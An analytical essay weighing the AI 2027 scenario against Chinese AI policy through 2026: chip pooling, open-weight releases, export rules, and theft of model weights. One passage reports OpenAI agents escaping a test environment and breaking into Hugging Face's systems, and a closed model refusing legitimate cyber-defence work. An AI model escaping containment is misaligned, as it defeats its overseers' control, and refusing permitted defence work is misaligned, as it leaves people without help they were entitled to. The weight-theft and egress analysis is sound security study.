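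This gives the state a say over what companies release. Its tools for moving chips between companies are less tested, but they include deciding which companies may import Nvidia's H200. It could also redirect state-owned companies' data centres without taking anything from a private owner.

Another route is state ownership. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state money is reshaping the funding of Chinese technology companies. DeepSeek is an example. State investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) it raised in October, up from 2% of its first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan each time, so the increase came from other state investors, such as China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China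 Life.

State investors supplied about 19% of the money in DeepSeek's two funding rounds, and technology companies supplied about 42%. The rounds sold only part of the company, so the state investors' share is far from control. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising. A company that received pooled chips from the state would have less reason to worry about chip prices.

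The government also has a standard way of running big technology drives, which officials call the "new national system". According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to put breakthroughs to use at scale. Jamestown argues that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy, but the system it describes still involves several companies.

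AI 2027 accepts that Beijing was already trying hard to build up its chip industry, but there the state has mostly spread its money across companies. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, reported that in July 2026 China Life was about to set up a $737 million semiconductor fund as Beijing called for "patient" capital. Huawei, Moore Threads and others still design competing AI chips. If the leadership has not merged its chip designers, which it has worried about for longer, it is hard to see why it would merge its AI companies first.

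Scholars of Chinese AI policy also tend to reject the idea that the state simply gives orders. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that central and local governments take "a subtle and collaborative approach". Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the phrase "managed pluralism". Neither work is a response to the scenario, and a government can change its habits in an emergency, but the General Secretary would have to break these habits to pool the country's chips in one project.

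Local governments might resist too. American Affairs describes a division of labour in AI policy between the central government, provinces and cities that has no American equivalent. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have all written "global AI competitiveness" into their plans for 2026 to 2030, according to *China Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Anhui is building its own AI chip industry. Under a national project, each would give up chips it needs for its own targets.

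A national project may be able to use idle chips, which would be easier than taking them from companies. Xinhua reported that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. If the industry ministry measures capacity in the way that is usual for the H100, that is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, not far above ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for the mainland. Xinhua also reported that China's computing facilities as a whole were 71.4% utilised. If AI chips stood idle at the same rate, the state could have used more than 600,000 H100-equivalents without taking any that companies were using. But many of these are probably in the small, scattered clusters that the scenario leaves out of the pool.

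### What Chinese companies would lose

Sending more than 80% of new chips to Tianwan would leave Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance with little room to expand their AI services. It would also undercut the government's own AI+ plan, which needs chips to run models across the economy. A lot of money depends on those services. Shanghai alone had 394 sizeable AI companies in 2025, with a combined output of 637 billion yuan ($94 billion).

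Beijing has accepted this kind of cost before. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

- Until early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little.
- From 2020 to late 2022, it cracked down on technology companies.
- From 2022 to early 2025, it loosened its grip to revive growth and catch up.
- Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, it has been at a crossroads, with faster adoption of AI but doubts about whether its strategy pays.

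Sheehan's explanation for the swings counts against the scenario. He thinks the government cracks down when it feels confident and doesn't need the companies, and gives them more freedom when it feels behind. After ChatGPT it felt behind and eased off. Since DeepSeek it has felt better about its position and has become more willing to interfere. In AI 2027, however, the General Secretary takes control because China is falling behind. If Sheehan is right, a takeover would be more likely after a major Chinese success.

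One reply is that the General Secretary in the scenario believes AGI is near, and no earlier Chinese leader has made technology policy with that belief. A leader who thought the next two years would decide everything might not care about cloud companies' profits. Whether China would pool its chips therefore depends almost entirely on what its leaders want from AI.

Pooling chips could also hold back innovation outside the project. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* treats compute as the most fundamental ingredient of AI, which favours pooling, but it argues from the Soviet example that a country needs a long series of innovations in technology, business and institutions, each building on the last. A single project might produce a breakthrough but leave too few chips for the companies that would have put it to use.

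### Training one model on many kinds of chip

A single national project would combine Nvidia chips of several generations, some legal and some smuggled, with chips from Huawei and smaller Chinese designers. Thousands of chips have to work in step to train a large model, so a slow or badly connected group can hold up the rest. According to AI Futures Project, some of these chips do not connect efficiently, the non-Nvidia ones can't use CUDA (Nvidia's programming software), and mixing them makes the training code slower and more likely to fail.

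In the scenario, the stolen Agent-2 solves most of these problems within about a month, because they mainly take effort and testing. That is plausible for a model almost as good as the top human research engineers, but it makes this part of the story depend on the theft, which happens about eight months after the pooling starts. Until then, DeepCent would face the kind of trouble DeepSeek had with R2 on Huawei's chips.

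DeepCent could largely avoid the problem of mixing chips by using different chips for different work. Dean expects a leading AI company to use about 40% of its compute for training runs in 2026 and about 20% by the end of 2027. The rest goes to work that is easier to split up, such as generating training data, running experiments and serving customers. Huawei's chips compare much better with Nvidia's at running finished models than at training them, so a pooled project could keep its Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for most of the rest. It would lose some efficiency, but mixing chips looks like the least serious of the obstacles.

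Chinese companies are also learning to build large clusters from a single type of domestic chip. In September 2026, JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced a plan to build a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads processors, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Moore Threads had previously built clusters of up to tens of thousands of processors. JD Cloud plans to offer the new cluster to companies across many industries, so the cluster will add to the number of separate projects.

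### Building Tianwan in time

The zone has about eight months, from mid-2026 to February 2027, to reach 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts. For comparison, OpenAI's total data-centre capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

Power would be a problem, but probably not the worst one. The scenario allows 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. Dean's average for 2026 is 0.7 kilowatts, and Huawei's large systems use about twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same performance, so a zone full of Huawei systems might need nearly 3 gigawatts. China builds power stations quickly, and AI 2027 describes Tianwan as the largest nuclear plant in the world. But Tianwan's reactors already supply other customers, who would have to get their electricity elsewhere.

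The chips would be harder to find. By Xinhua's figures, China added about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026, or roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At that pace, if 80% of new chips went to Tianwan, the zone would take about 21 months to reach 2 million, or almost 11 months if the pace doubled. A project that began in mid-2026 would probably have had a large, half-empty site by February 2027.

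China might not need a single site, though. In the scenario, OpenBrain's cluster is a network of campuses across the United States, linked by so much optical fibre that they work almost as if they were next door to one another. China has been working on something similar. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, relays Chinese media reports of a network that links data centres across about 2,000 kilometres and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The project's director gave the example of a model that takes 500,000 training steps. Each step takes 16 seconds on the network and over 20 seconds longer without it, so training takes about 93 days instead of more than 208. These are the project's own claims, reported second-hand.

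The government also has a much larger plan to link the country's computing centres in one national grid. Officials presented the decades-long effort at the World AI Conference in July 2026, China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reported. They want getting computing power to be as simple as switching on a light. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), sees the latest Five-Year Plan as an attempt to get more out of the hardware China already has, through national planning, tighter oversight of local governments and wider use of cloud services.

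The grid is meant to give everyone access, which seems the opposite of the CDZ. But a government that could direct work to any data centre in the country could also give most of the capacity to one project without moving any chips. If China pools its compute, it may well do so through this grid, and security would then be the main remaining reason to build at Tianwan.

### ChinaTalk's odds of nationalisation

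In July 2026 four writers at ChinaTalk tried to predict how Beijing would react when a Chinese company built a model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* tells three stories about an imaginary Z.ai model called GLM 6:

- **Let it rip.** Z.ai publishes the weights at once, and the government tightens its rules only afterwards.
- **Glasswing with Chinese characteristics.** Ministries and big state-owned companies get the model first and use it to fix their own software. Trusted private companies follow, and the public gets a weakened version. The name comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview.
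- **The black box.** The state keeps the full model for itself and partly absorbs Z.ai.

The third story, which is fictional, is the closest to AI 2027. Officials summon Z.ai's founder two days after the company hands over the model. The company gets a lucrative contract, and the state "persuades" rival developers to sign over computing power, including what they rent in Southeast Asia. Researchers on the government side must undergo vetting and surrender their passports.

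The four writers put the probability of this outcome at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Jordan Schneider (15%) thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce frontier technology by itself. He expects tighter regulation and minority state shareholdings instead. Lily Ottinger (20%) doubts that the Party would expect to do better than private companies that already make such good models. Aqib Zakaria (10%) said on the ChinaTalk podcast *Kimi and Xi* that nationalisation would be "a complete U-turn" from Xi's speech in Shanghai that month.

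Irene Zhang gave the 45% figure. She points out that China has a long record of secret strategic projects, from the nuclear programme to the industrial cities Mao had built in the remote west, and that a frontier model is easier to hide than a factory. Nobody outside knows what chips are in China's data centres or how heavily they are used. On the podcast she argued that China can risk taking over one company because it has so many. If the state kept Moonshot's next model for itself, Z.ai, Alibaba or ByteDance would eventually match it.

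That last argument supports taking over one laboratory but not merging them all, because a merger would eliminate the spare laboratories that keep the losses from a takeover small. The state in Zhang's story also wants a weapon and fears letting others have it, but it isn't trying to win a race to superintelligence. Z.ai's rivals sign over "a good amount" of their compute but go on building models. Zhang is the writer most inclined to expect nationalisation, yet she describes something smaller than the project AI 2027 has China begin in 2026.

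Zhang thinks staffing could be one obstacle. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have lived abroad. Beijing might not trust them with secret work but would have nobody else to do it. AI Futures Project expects a similar difficulty, with many researchers quitting if a government isolates them on a secure base and takes away their phones. Yet in its scenario, China's best researchers eventually move to Tianwan, and the scenario does not describe any of them refusing.

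Sheehan, who took no part in the scoring, called a takeover by the security services unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". He thought it would be a very bad idea because they do not know how to train models. The question may soon become more pressing, since the think tank IAPS, according to the same interview, expects a Chinese model to match Mythos by February 2027, the month when China steals Agent-2 in AI 2027.

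### What had happened by December 2026

Several Chinese companies were building separately in the autumn of 2026. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), DeepSeek was reportedly building its own large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that analysts expected the company to list on the stock market soon. A government about to nationalise DeepSeek would have little reason to let it sell shares to the public.

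The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are starting to build their own large language models from scratch, and likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. In the scenario, companies like these would be sending their new chips to Tianwan.

Wuhan's project on AI that learns by acting in the physical world is linked to a development zone, but it is very different from AI 2027's CDZ. CSET names the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei as partners, and the planned rollout would spread the work across the country.

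China could have a secret project that is still in its first months, but the one AI 2027 describes would by now be taking more than 90% of the country's new chips, which would be hard to hide.

### Whether the assumption favours China

AI Futures Project anticipated much of this criticism. In *Why America Wins* it describes its assumptions as conservative, meaning that each one understates the American lead. It assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly, that China centralises almost all its compute while the United States barely centralises at all, and that China does this quickly, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027.

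If China doesn't centralise, DeepCent has less compute and the American lead is longer. That is a good answer to critics who object only that China won't centralise. It is a weaker answer to those who think the scenario underrates China, because their case doesn't depend on centralisation. Moonshot came within 64 days of the American frontier on one measure without a national project. Competition among several laboratories may suit China better than a merger, since each can copy what works for the others.

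The assumption that China pools its chips also affects the plot more than the word "conservative" suggests. OpenBrain's leaders argue against a pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent had a third of China's chips, it could still steal Agent-2, but it would have half as many chips to run the model on and would fall behind again sooner. American officials would have more room to slow down, while Beijing would have even more reason to try another theft.

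## Open release or a closed national champion

The strongest Chinese AI models of 2026 were free for anyone to download, including American competitors. AI 2027 expects Chinese companies to keep publishing while they trail and to become secretive in 2027, once they near the frontier. They did keep publishing up to December 2026, which is before the predicted turn to secrecy. In October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, but the draft rules would allow open releases almost automatically.

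### The reasoning in the security forecast

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, another of the scenario's supplements, argues that a company trailing by six months loses little by publishing, because it is unlikely to discover anything that would help the leader, and that Chinese companies gain by learning from one another. Publishing becomes riskier once Chinese researchers reach the frontier of algorithms, because their published ideas might then speed up the Americans.

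Dean rates how well each side keeps its algorithmic secrets on a five-level scale adapted from the think tank RAND. Until China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, he puts it at level 2, which is enough to stop a professional hacker with about $10,000 to spend. The theft closes much of the gap and makes Beijing more afraid of American sabotage. By mid-2027 the Chinese project has isolated its researchers from one another, put them under surveillance and reached level 4, which should withstand an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency.

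Dean writes about "open source" in general, but a company can publish a model's weights and still hide its training methods. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a range from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models anyone can download, and notes that few developers also share their training data and code. Dean's reason for secrecy applies mainly to methods, since they would help a rival build something better.

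China also has a reason to withhold weights, which becomes stronger as AI takes over research. In AI 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027. If DeepCent published a model better than anyone else's, the rest of the world could run nine copies of it for every one that China ran. That advantage matters only if the model is better than what American companies already have in-house, so a Chinese model could top every public ranking without giving Beijing this reason to withhold its weights.

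### Who published and who held back

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and Moonshot and Alibaba released strong open models later that year. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were each the best Chinese model for a time, and all four have open weights.

The larger technology companies are more selective about what they release. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, for its own service, and ByteDance's main Doubao models are closed. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both closed and open models. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that Alibaba was holding back some models for business reasons and that the government was not pressing any lab to close its models. Alibaba and ByteDance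 already have cloud services and many users, so they probably have less to gain from giving a model away.

### The terms of the Kimi K3 release

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and the free download as 1.56 terabytes. Developers can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026).

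Moonshot lets anyone use K3 freely for internal research or build it into products for customers, according to its announcement quoted in 澎湃新闻's *Kimi K3全面开源*. The company also released some of its methods, in a technical report and three pieces of software from its training system, but its list of releases did not include the training data.

Aqib Zakaria said on the ChinaTalk podcast that running K3 takes about a dozen AI chips and a couple of million dollars. Most individuals can't afford that, but a medium-sized company, a university or a criminal group could.

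### Why companies give models away

Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve its customers. Within 48 hours of K3's launch, requests had nearly reached the limit of its computing cluster, and on 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure and help it compete with closed American models. An American cloud company that offers K3 may be running it on Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not legally buy. Open release therefore gets around export controls for serving customers, but not for training.

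Openness can also win users for a model that is not the best. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told reporters that if open and closed models became equally capable, open ones would be the "absolute winner", because everyone who builds on them gains. Officials are proud of the results so far. *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (陈, 2026) reported that in July the industry ministry put worldwide downloads of open-source models at more than 10 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, since one developer's automated systems may download the same file many times. 澎湃新闻 also cites foreign reports that Chinese models account for 60% of use on platforms such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do.

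Foreign customers may not want to send their data to a company in China or depend on a service that either government could cut off. They can avoid both problems by running open weights on their own servers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets. Open weights reduce that disadvantage, though customers still have to trust that the model has no hidden faults.

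Chinese researchers also like publishing. Researchers told Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who visited several Chinese labs, that openness was "in our blood" because they had learned so much from open-source software. Publishing also gives China some of the benefits of the national project in AI 2027, where the General Secretary has to order the companies to share their ideas. DeepSeek or Z.ai can use Moonshot's training software without any such order, although OpenAI can use it too.

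### The pressures to close

The main commercial problem with giving away a model is having to compete with everyone else who sells access to it. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk thinks Moonshot can keep following the leaders closely but will struggle to earn the money it needs to match them. Openness also hurts other Chinese developers. Z.ai's shares had fallen 45% in a month when Schneider spoke, and he thought K3 had not helped. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, argues that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" of "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would lose a lot in such a world.

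Moonshot's partial solution is to sell access to a model before publishing its weights. It waited 11 days with K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro. A company could wait several months and still call itself open.

Secrecy can reduce revenue. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. A government ban on foreign access would therefore remove much of the companies' growth.

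The security argument for keeping models closed concerns hacking, since nobody can recall published weights and users can remove a model's safeguards. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. They would presumably not want criminals to have a Chinese equivalent either. But Zakaria doubts that China's regulators test models for hacking ability before release. His colleague Irene Zhang thinks the regulators are in close enough contact with the labs to know what the models can do. If Zakaria is right, a company could publish a dangerous model before anyone in government thought about stopping it.

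State control is the pressure closest to AI 2027's prediction. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, including unreleased ones. Officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Basic tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would need security reviews, and the most sensitive frontier models could not be published or shared abroad.

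### Xi's promise of openness

Less than two weeks after the reports of those meetings, Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He committed to openness and shared benefits, to keeping AI safe and controllable, to cultural diversity, and to global governance by consensus. He promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and presented a new 29-country organisation for cooperation on AI as a milestone. He also called for early-warning and emergency systems so that AI "always remains under human control".

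Kristy Loke, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues, takes the promise seriously. She sees the speech as the result of a development that began with American sanctions on Chinese technology companies in 2018. She thinks openness means sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as weights. In her view, Beijing has implicitly rejected the idea that a frontier lead of a few months could be decisive. She expects narrow bans on clear misuse but no general ban on open models.

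The ChinaTalk writers were more cautious:

- Schneider compared the speech with Xi's 2017 address at Davos, which presented China as open for business. Within weeks, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system. He thinks the 2026 speech may be the high point of Chinese talk about openness.
- Zakaria suspected that some companies wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to.
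- Ottinger thought Xi was reassuring researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.
- Zhang found the themes consistent with official documents since about 2022. She noted that Xi's closing quotation came from a debate in 81 BC about how far the state should control the salt and iron industries.

If Loke is right about Beijing's view of a short lead, the scenario's reason for China to stop releasing models openly would not apply. But the speech is weak evidence for her view. AI 2027 also expects China to favour openness while it is behind, so a leader who planned to close later would have had good reason to give the same speech. Better evidence will come when a Chinese company has something American companies lack.

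### The October export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. They cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

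The draft treats ways of taking a model abroad differently, according to the ministry's explanation in Xinhua:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model online or through an app | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
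| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Gets an automatic licence |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under the rules as written, a Chinese company could more easily release a restricted model to the whole world than install it for one foreign customer. This makes more sense if Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models but also wants to know who receives its technology than if it is trying to keep its best AI secret.

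Graylin and colleagues had offered three explanations for why the companies felt no pressure to close their models while the ministry was discussing restrictions: the companies did not know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions would be narrower than a general closure. The October draft supports the third. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that on 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also reassured companies that they could keep selling as usual, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after the draft appeared.

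Even so, the rules would let Beijing quickly stop open releases, because the ministry could end automatic licensing. Trivium China describes Beijing as balancing the competitiveness of its models against security risks, and that balance could shift. The draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, which strong general-purpose models can write. If the ministry applied the ban to those models, it could block the release of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos.

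### What openness changes in the story

In AI 2027, DeepCent's progress benefits only DeepCent. If it published its best model, OpenBrain's American competitors, which are further behind, could catch up with DeepCent overnight, as could any country or company with enough chips. OpenBrain would then face many competitors two months behind it instead of a single one. Its leaders could still argue that pausing was dangerous, but beating China would no longer be a sufficient reason not to pause.

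Open release would also make it harder for the Chinese government to build up a secret lead. Testers can run a published model on their own servers, as the US government did with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so American officials could measure what China's best public model can do. They would still have to guess about any models held back. Zhang infers that China has models approved for handling state secrets, because guidance its internet regulator issued in October 2025 bars officials from putting such secrets into unapproved ones. The approved models need not be stronger than the public ones, since an agency could run an open model on a closed network.

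The theft in AI 2027 gives China an extra reason to keep its models closed, because DeepCent would give away China's advantage by publishing a model built on the stolen Agent-2. Real Chinese companies are not publicly known to have a stolen model to protect, so they may keep releasing their models openly at a point where DeepCent would not.

Open releases also spread capability without theft. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence spends months planning to steal one American model, but in reality anyone could legally download K3 in July 2026.

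Hugging Face, the American platform that hosts the K3 download, had already shown how useful this can be. That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. According to Graylin and colleagues, an American closed model refused to help with cyber defence when Hugging Face investigated, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Defenders have to examine attack code, and a closed model's safeguards may wrongly flag this as an attempt to write it. The advantage of GLM-5.2 was that Hugging Face could use it without asking Z.ai for permission, not that it was the strongest model available. The US government's tests put its hacking ability about four months behind the American frontier.

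Loke concludes that the AI contest between the two countries is not inherently zero-sum. The episode supports her on defence, but attackers can use GLM-5.2 too, and no company can refuse them. It was only one case, and a different American model might have agreed to help.

### What would count as the turn to secrecy

A single company closing its best model would not be enough, because Alibaba has done that for commercial reasons. The prediction would look right if several of these things happened in 2027, at about the same time:

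| Sign | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all withhold their best models for many months | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch |
| Companies stop publishing their training methods | Moonshot released a technical report and training software with K3 |
| The government refuses open releases or removes the automatic licence | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for open release in October |
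| Projects isolate and monitor their researchers | The Straits Times reported that travel curbs now cover top AI staff at private firms |

The travel curbs come closest to what Dean forecasts, but they may be meant to stop researchers from moving abroad rather than from talking to one another. Dean also expects that by the end of 2026 there will be a state-backed effort to protect Chinese weights from theft, but there is little sign of one while the best weights are free to download.

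China's reason for closing its models would matter as much as the closure itself. If Beijing blocked a model in 2027 because it was too good at hacking, Chinese companies could still publish weakened versions and their research, and would go on competing with one another. AI 2027 predicts a broader closure, in which China hides its methods because it thinks they could help the United States win. The clearest evidence for that would be a ban on publishing training methods that have no particular use in cyberattacks, especially if the ban came just after a Chinese company had overtaken its American competitors.

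## Whether China could steal a leading lab's model weights

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027 from OpenBrain, a fictional company that can keep out criminals but not a determined state. By December 2026, that was a fair description of the leading American labs. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the level that the scenario forecast for OpenBrain. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but that is weak evidence that none has, and the theft in the scenario doesn't happen until early 2027. AI 2027 is less convincing on how quickly thieves could copy out such a large file and why China would succeed only once.

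### RAND's five levels

Both the scenario and the reviews use a security scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scale has five security levels, one for each class of attacker. A lab at security level 3 (SL3) can stop attackers in the third class and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget | Time | People |
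|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days | A hobbyist |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks | One hacker or a group |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Up to $1 million | Months | About 10 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million | A year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Up to $1 billion | Years | About 1,000 |

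An ordinary state operation, at $10 million, is cheap compared with the value of a leading lab's weights. The same money would buy 250 of Nvidia's B300 chips at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. States run more than 100 operations of this size a year, so a lab at SL3 depends partly on not being targeted.

Dean defined the levels more precisely for AI 2027. In his version, a lab has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of that class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. SL3 therefore describes a lab's security only against criminals, and a lab at SL3 might defeat a state agency half the time or almost never.

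RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the strongest states, and that developing the necessary defences might take five years. Commercial models have to be online to earn money, so the problem is hardest for the companies with the most to protect.

### The theft in the scenario

Dean rates the leading American companies at SL2 in December 2024, mostly because about 1,000 employees at each could work directly with the weights, though he thought Google might already be at SL3. In his forecast, OpenBrain reaches SL3 by the end of 2026 and is still there in April 2027, two months after the theft. Its score on his finer scale rises from 3.3 to 3.8 over that period, so its security is improving quickly when China steals the weights but is still below the level that stops an ordinary state operation.

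China steals the weights by combining insider help with hacking. It already has spies at OpenBrain who pass on algorithmic secrets, and their access helps it copy the weights quickly. OpenBrain notices soon afterwards, too late to stop the transfer.

Chinese spies at OpenBrain are the most plausible part of the theft scenario. Dean estimates that in December 2026, 2,000 employees have access to the company's most important secrets and 20 of them work for China, willingly or under pressure. He starts from a rate of 0.5% in 2024, which he says roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, and raises it to 1% for 2026.

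These rates are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If a fraction p of employees are compromised, a group of n people contains at least one compromised person with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dean asked security specialists about a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project, chosen to avoid spies, and they gave a 51% chance that at least one would be compromised, which implies a rate of about 0.36%. Even at a tenth of that rate, a company that gave 2,000 people access would face the same chance.

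Algorithmic secrets are far smaller than weights. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of useful ideas a month with 2 terabytes of weights and puts the difference at a factor of about a million, though his figures give two billion. Stealing the weights means moving terabytes of data, which defenders can look for.

### How long the file takes to leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. Because model weights are large files, a limit can make stealing them slow. At 100 gigabytes a day, which is about 9 megabits a second and slower than many home internet connections, a thief would need 100 days to copy out a 10-terabyte file.

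After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain uses this defence for Agent-3, whose weights take up about 10 terabytes. It closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so another theft like the last one would take more than three months. China could still mount a much bigger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would have advance warning.

The size of the file therefore matters a great deal, and AI 2027 is inconsistent about it. The stolen model has 5 trillion parameters at half precision, or two bytes each, so the file should be 10 terabytes, but the scenario puts it at 2.5 terabytes. That would be right if OpenBrain stored each parameter in half a byte. Dean's own forecast for the largest models, at one byte per parameter, is 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 terabytes in April 2027.

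The smaller figure is less far-fetched than it looks. The published file of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up only a little over half a byte per parameter. If a lab's best model can be squeezed as much as K3, a thief gets the same model in a quarter of the time:

| File | Size | Days to leave at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 10 TB | 100 |
| 5 trillion parameters, one byte each | 5 TB | 50 |
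| 5 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 2.5 TB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 16 |

Only the first row meets Dean's standard of two months. A company would need to cap transfers out of its network at about 42 gigabytes a day for a 2.5-terabyte file to take 60 days to steal.

A data centre that serves the public cannot work under a cap that tight. OpenAI's service for developers handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026. If a tenth of those were in answers, at roughly four bytes each, about 8 terabytes of text left OpenAI every day, 80 times the cap in the example. A company with a model on sale has to put the barrier further inside, between the machines that hold the weights and everything else. RAND recommends developing hardware that lets answers out but not the weights. Output is easier to cap when a company keeps its model in-house, as OpenBrain does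 with Agent-2.

A cap also only slows a leak. That helps if somebody notices before the leak finishes, but a cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building.

The egress limit comes only after the theft, and it is unclear why OpenBrain waits if it can close its fast connections quickly and with little harm to its research. Dean says that restricting those connections is the main challenge in reaching SL3, and he places OpenBrain at SL3 before the theft. A company that had restricted them properly should not lose several terabytes quickly. The most charitable reading is that OpenBrain had restricted some connections and missed others, which fits its score of 3.3. Companies do leave such gaps, but the fast copy depends on one.

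At least one real company, Anthropic, has not waited. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems holding its weights. A thief in February 2027 might therefore have to work more slowly than the one in AI 2027, which would give defenders a better chance to catch the theft in progress.

### What the polls can support

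Dean relies on two polls of people at AI security events in addition to his own judgement. He took the first at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

Agreement of 78% is strong, but the claim was weaker than the scenario's. The question covered a five-year period, whereas AI 2027 has the theft happen in just over two years, and it did not specify China or the best model in the world. The 78% is also the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of a theft, since someone who thought a theft 55% likely would tick the same box as someone who was certain. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than other security specialists do.

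Seventeen of the same group of 27 agreed that no company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get a lab to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget above $100 billion.

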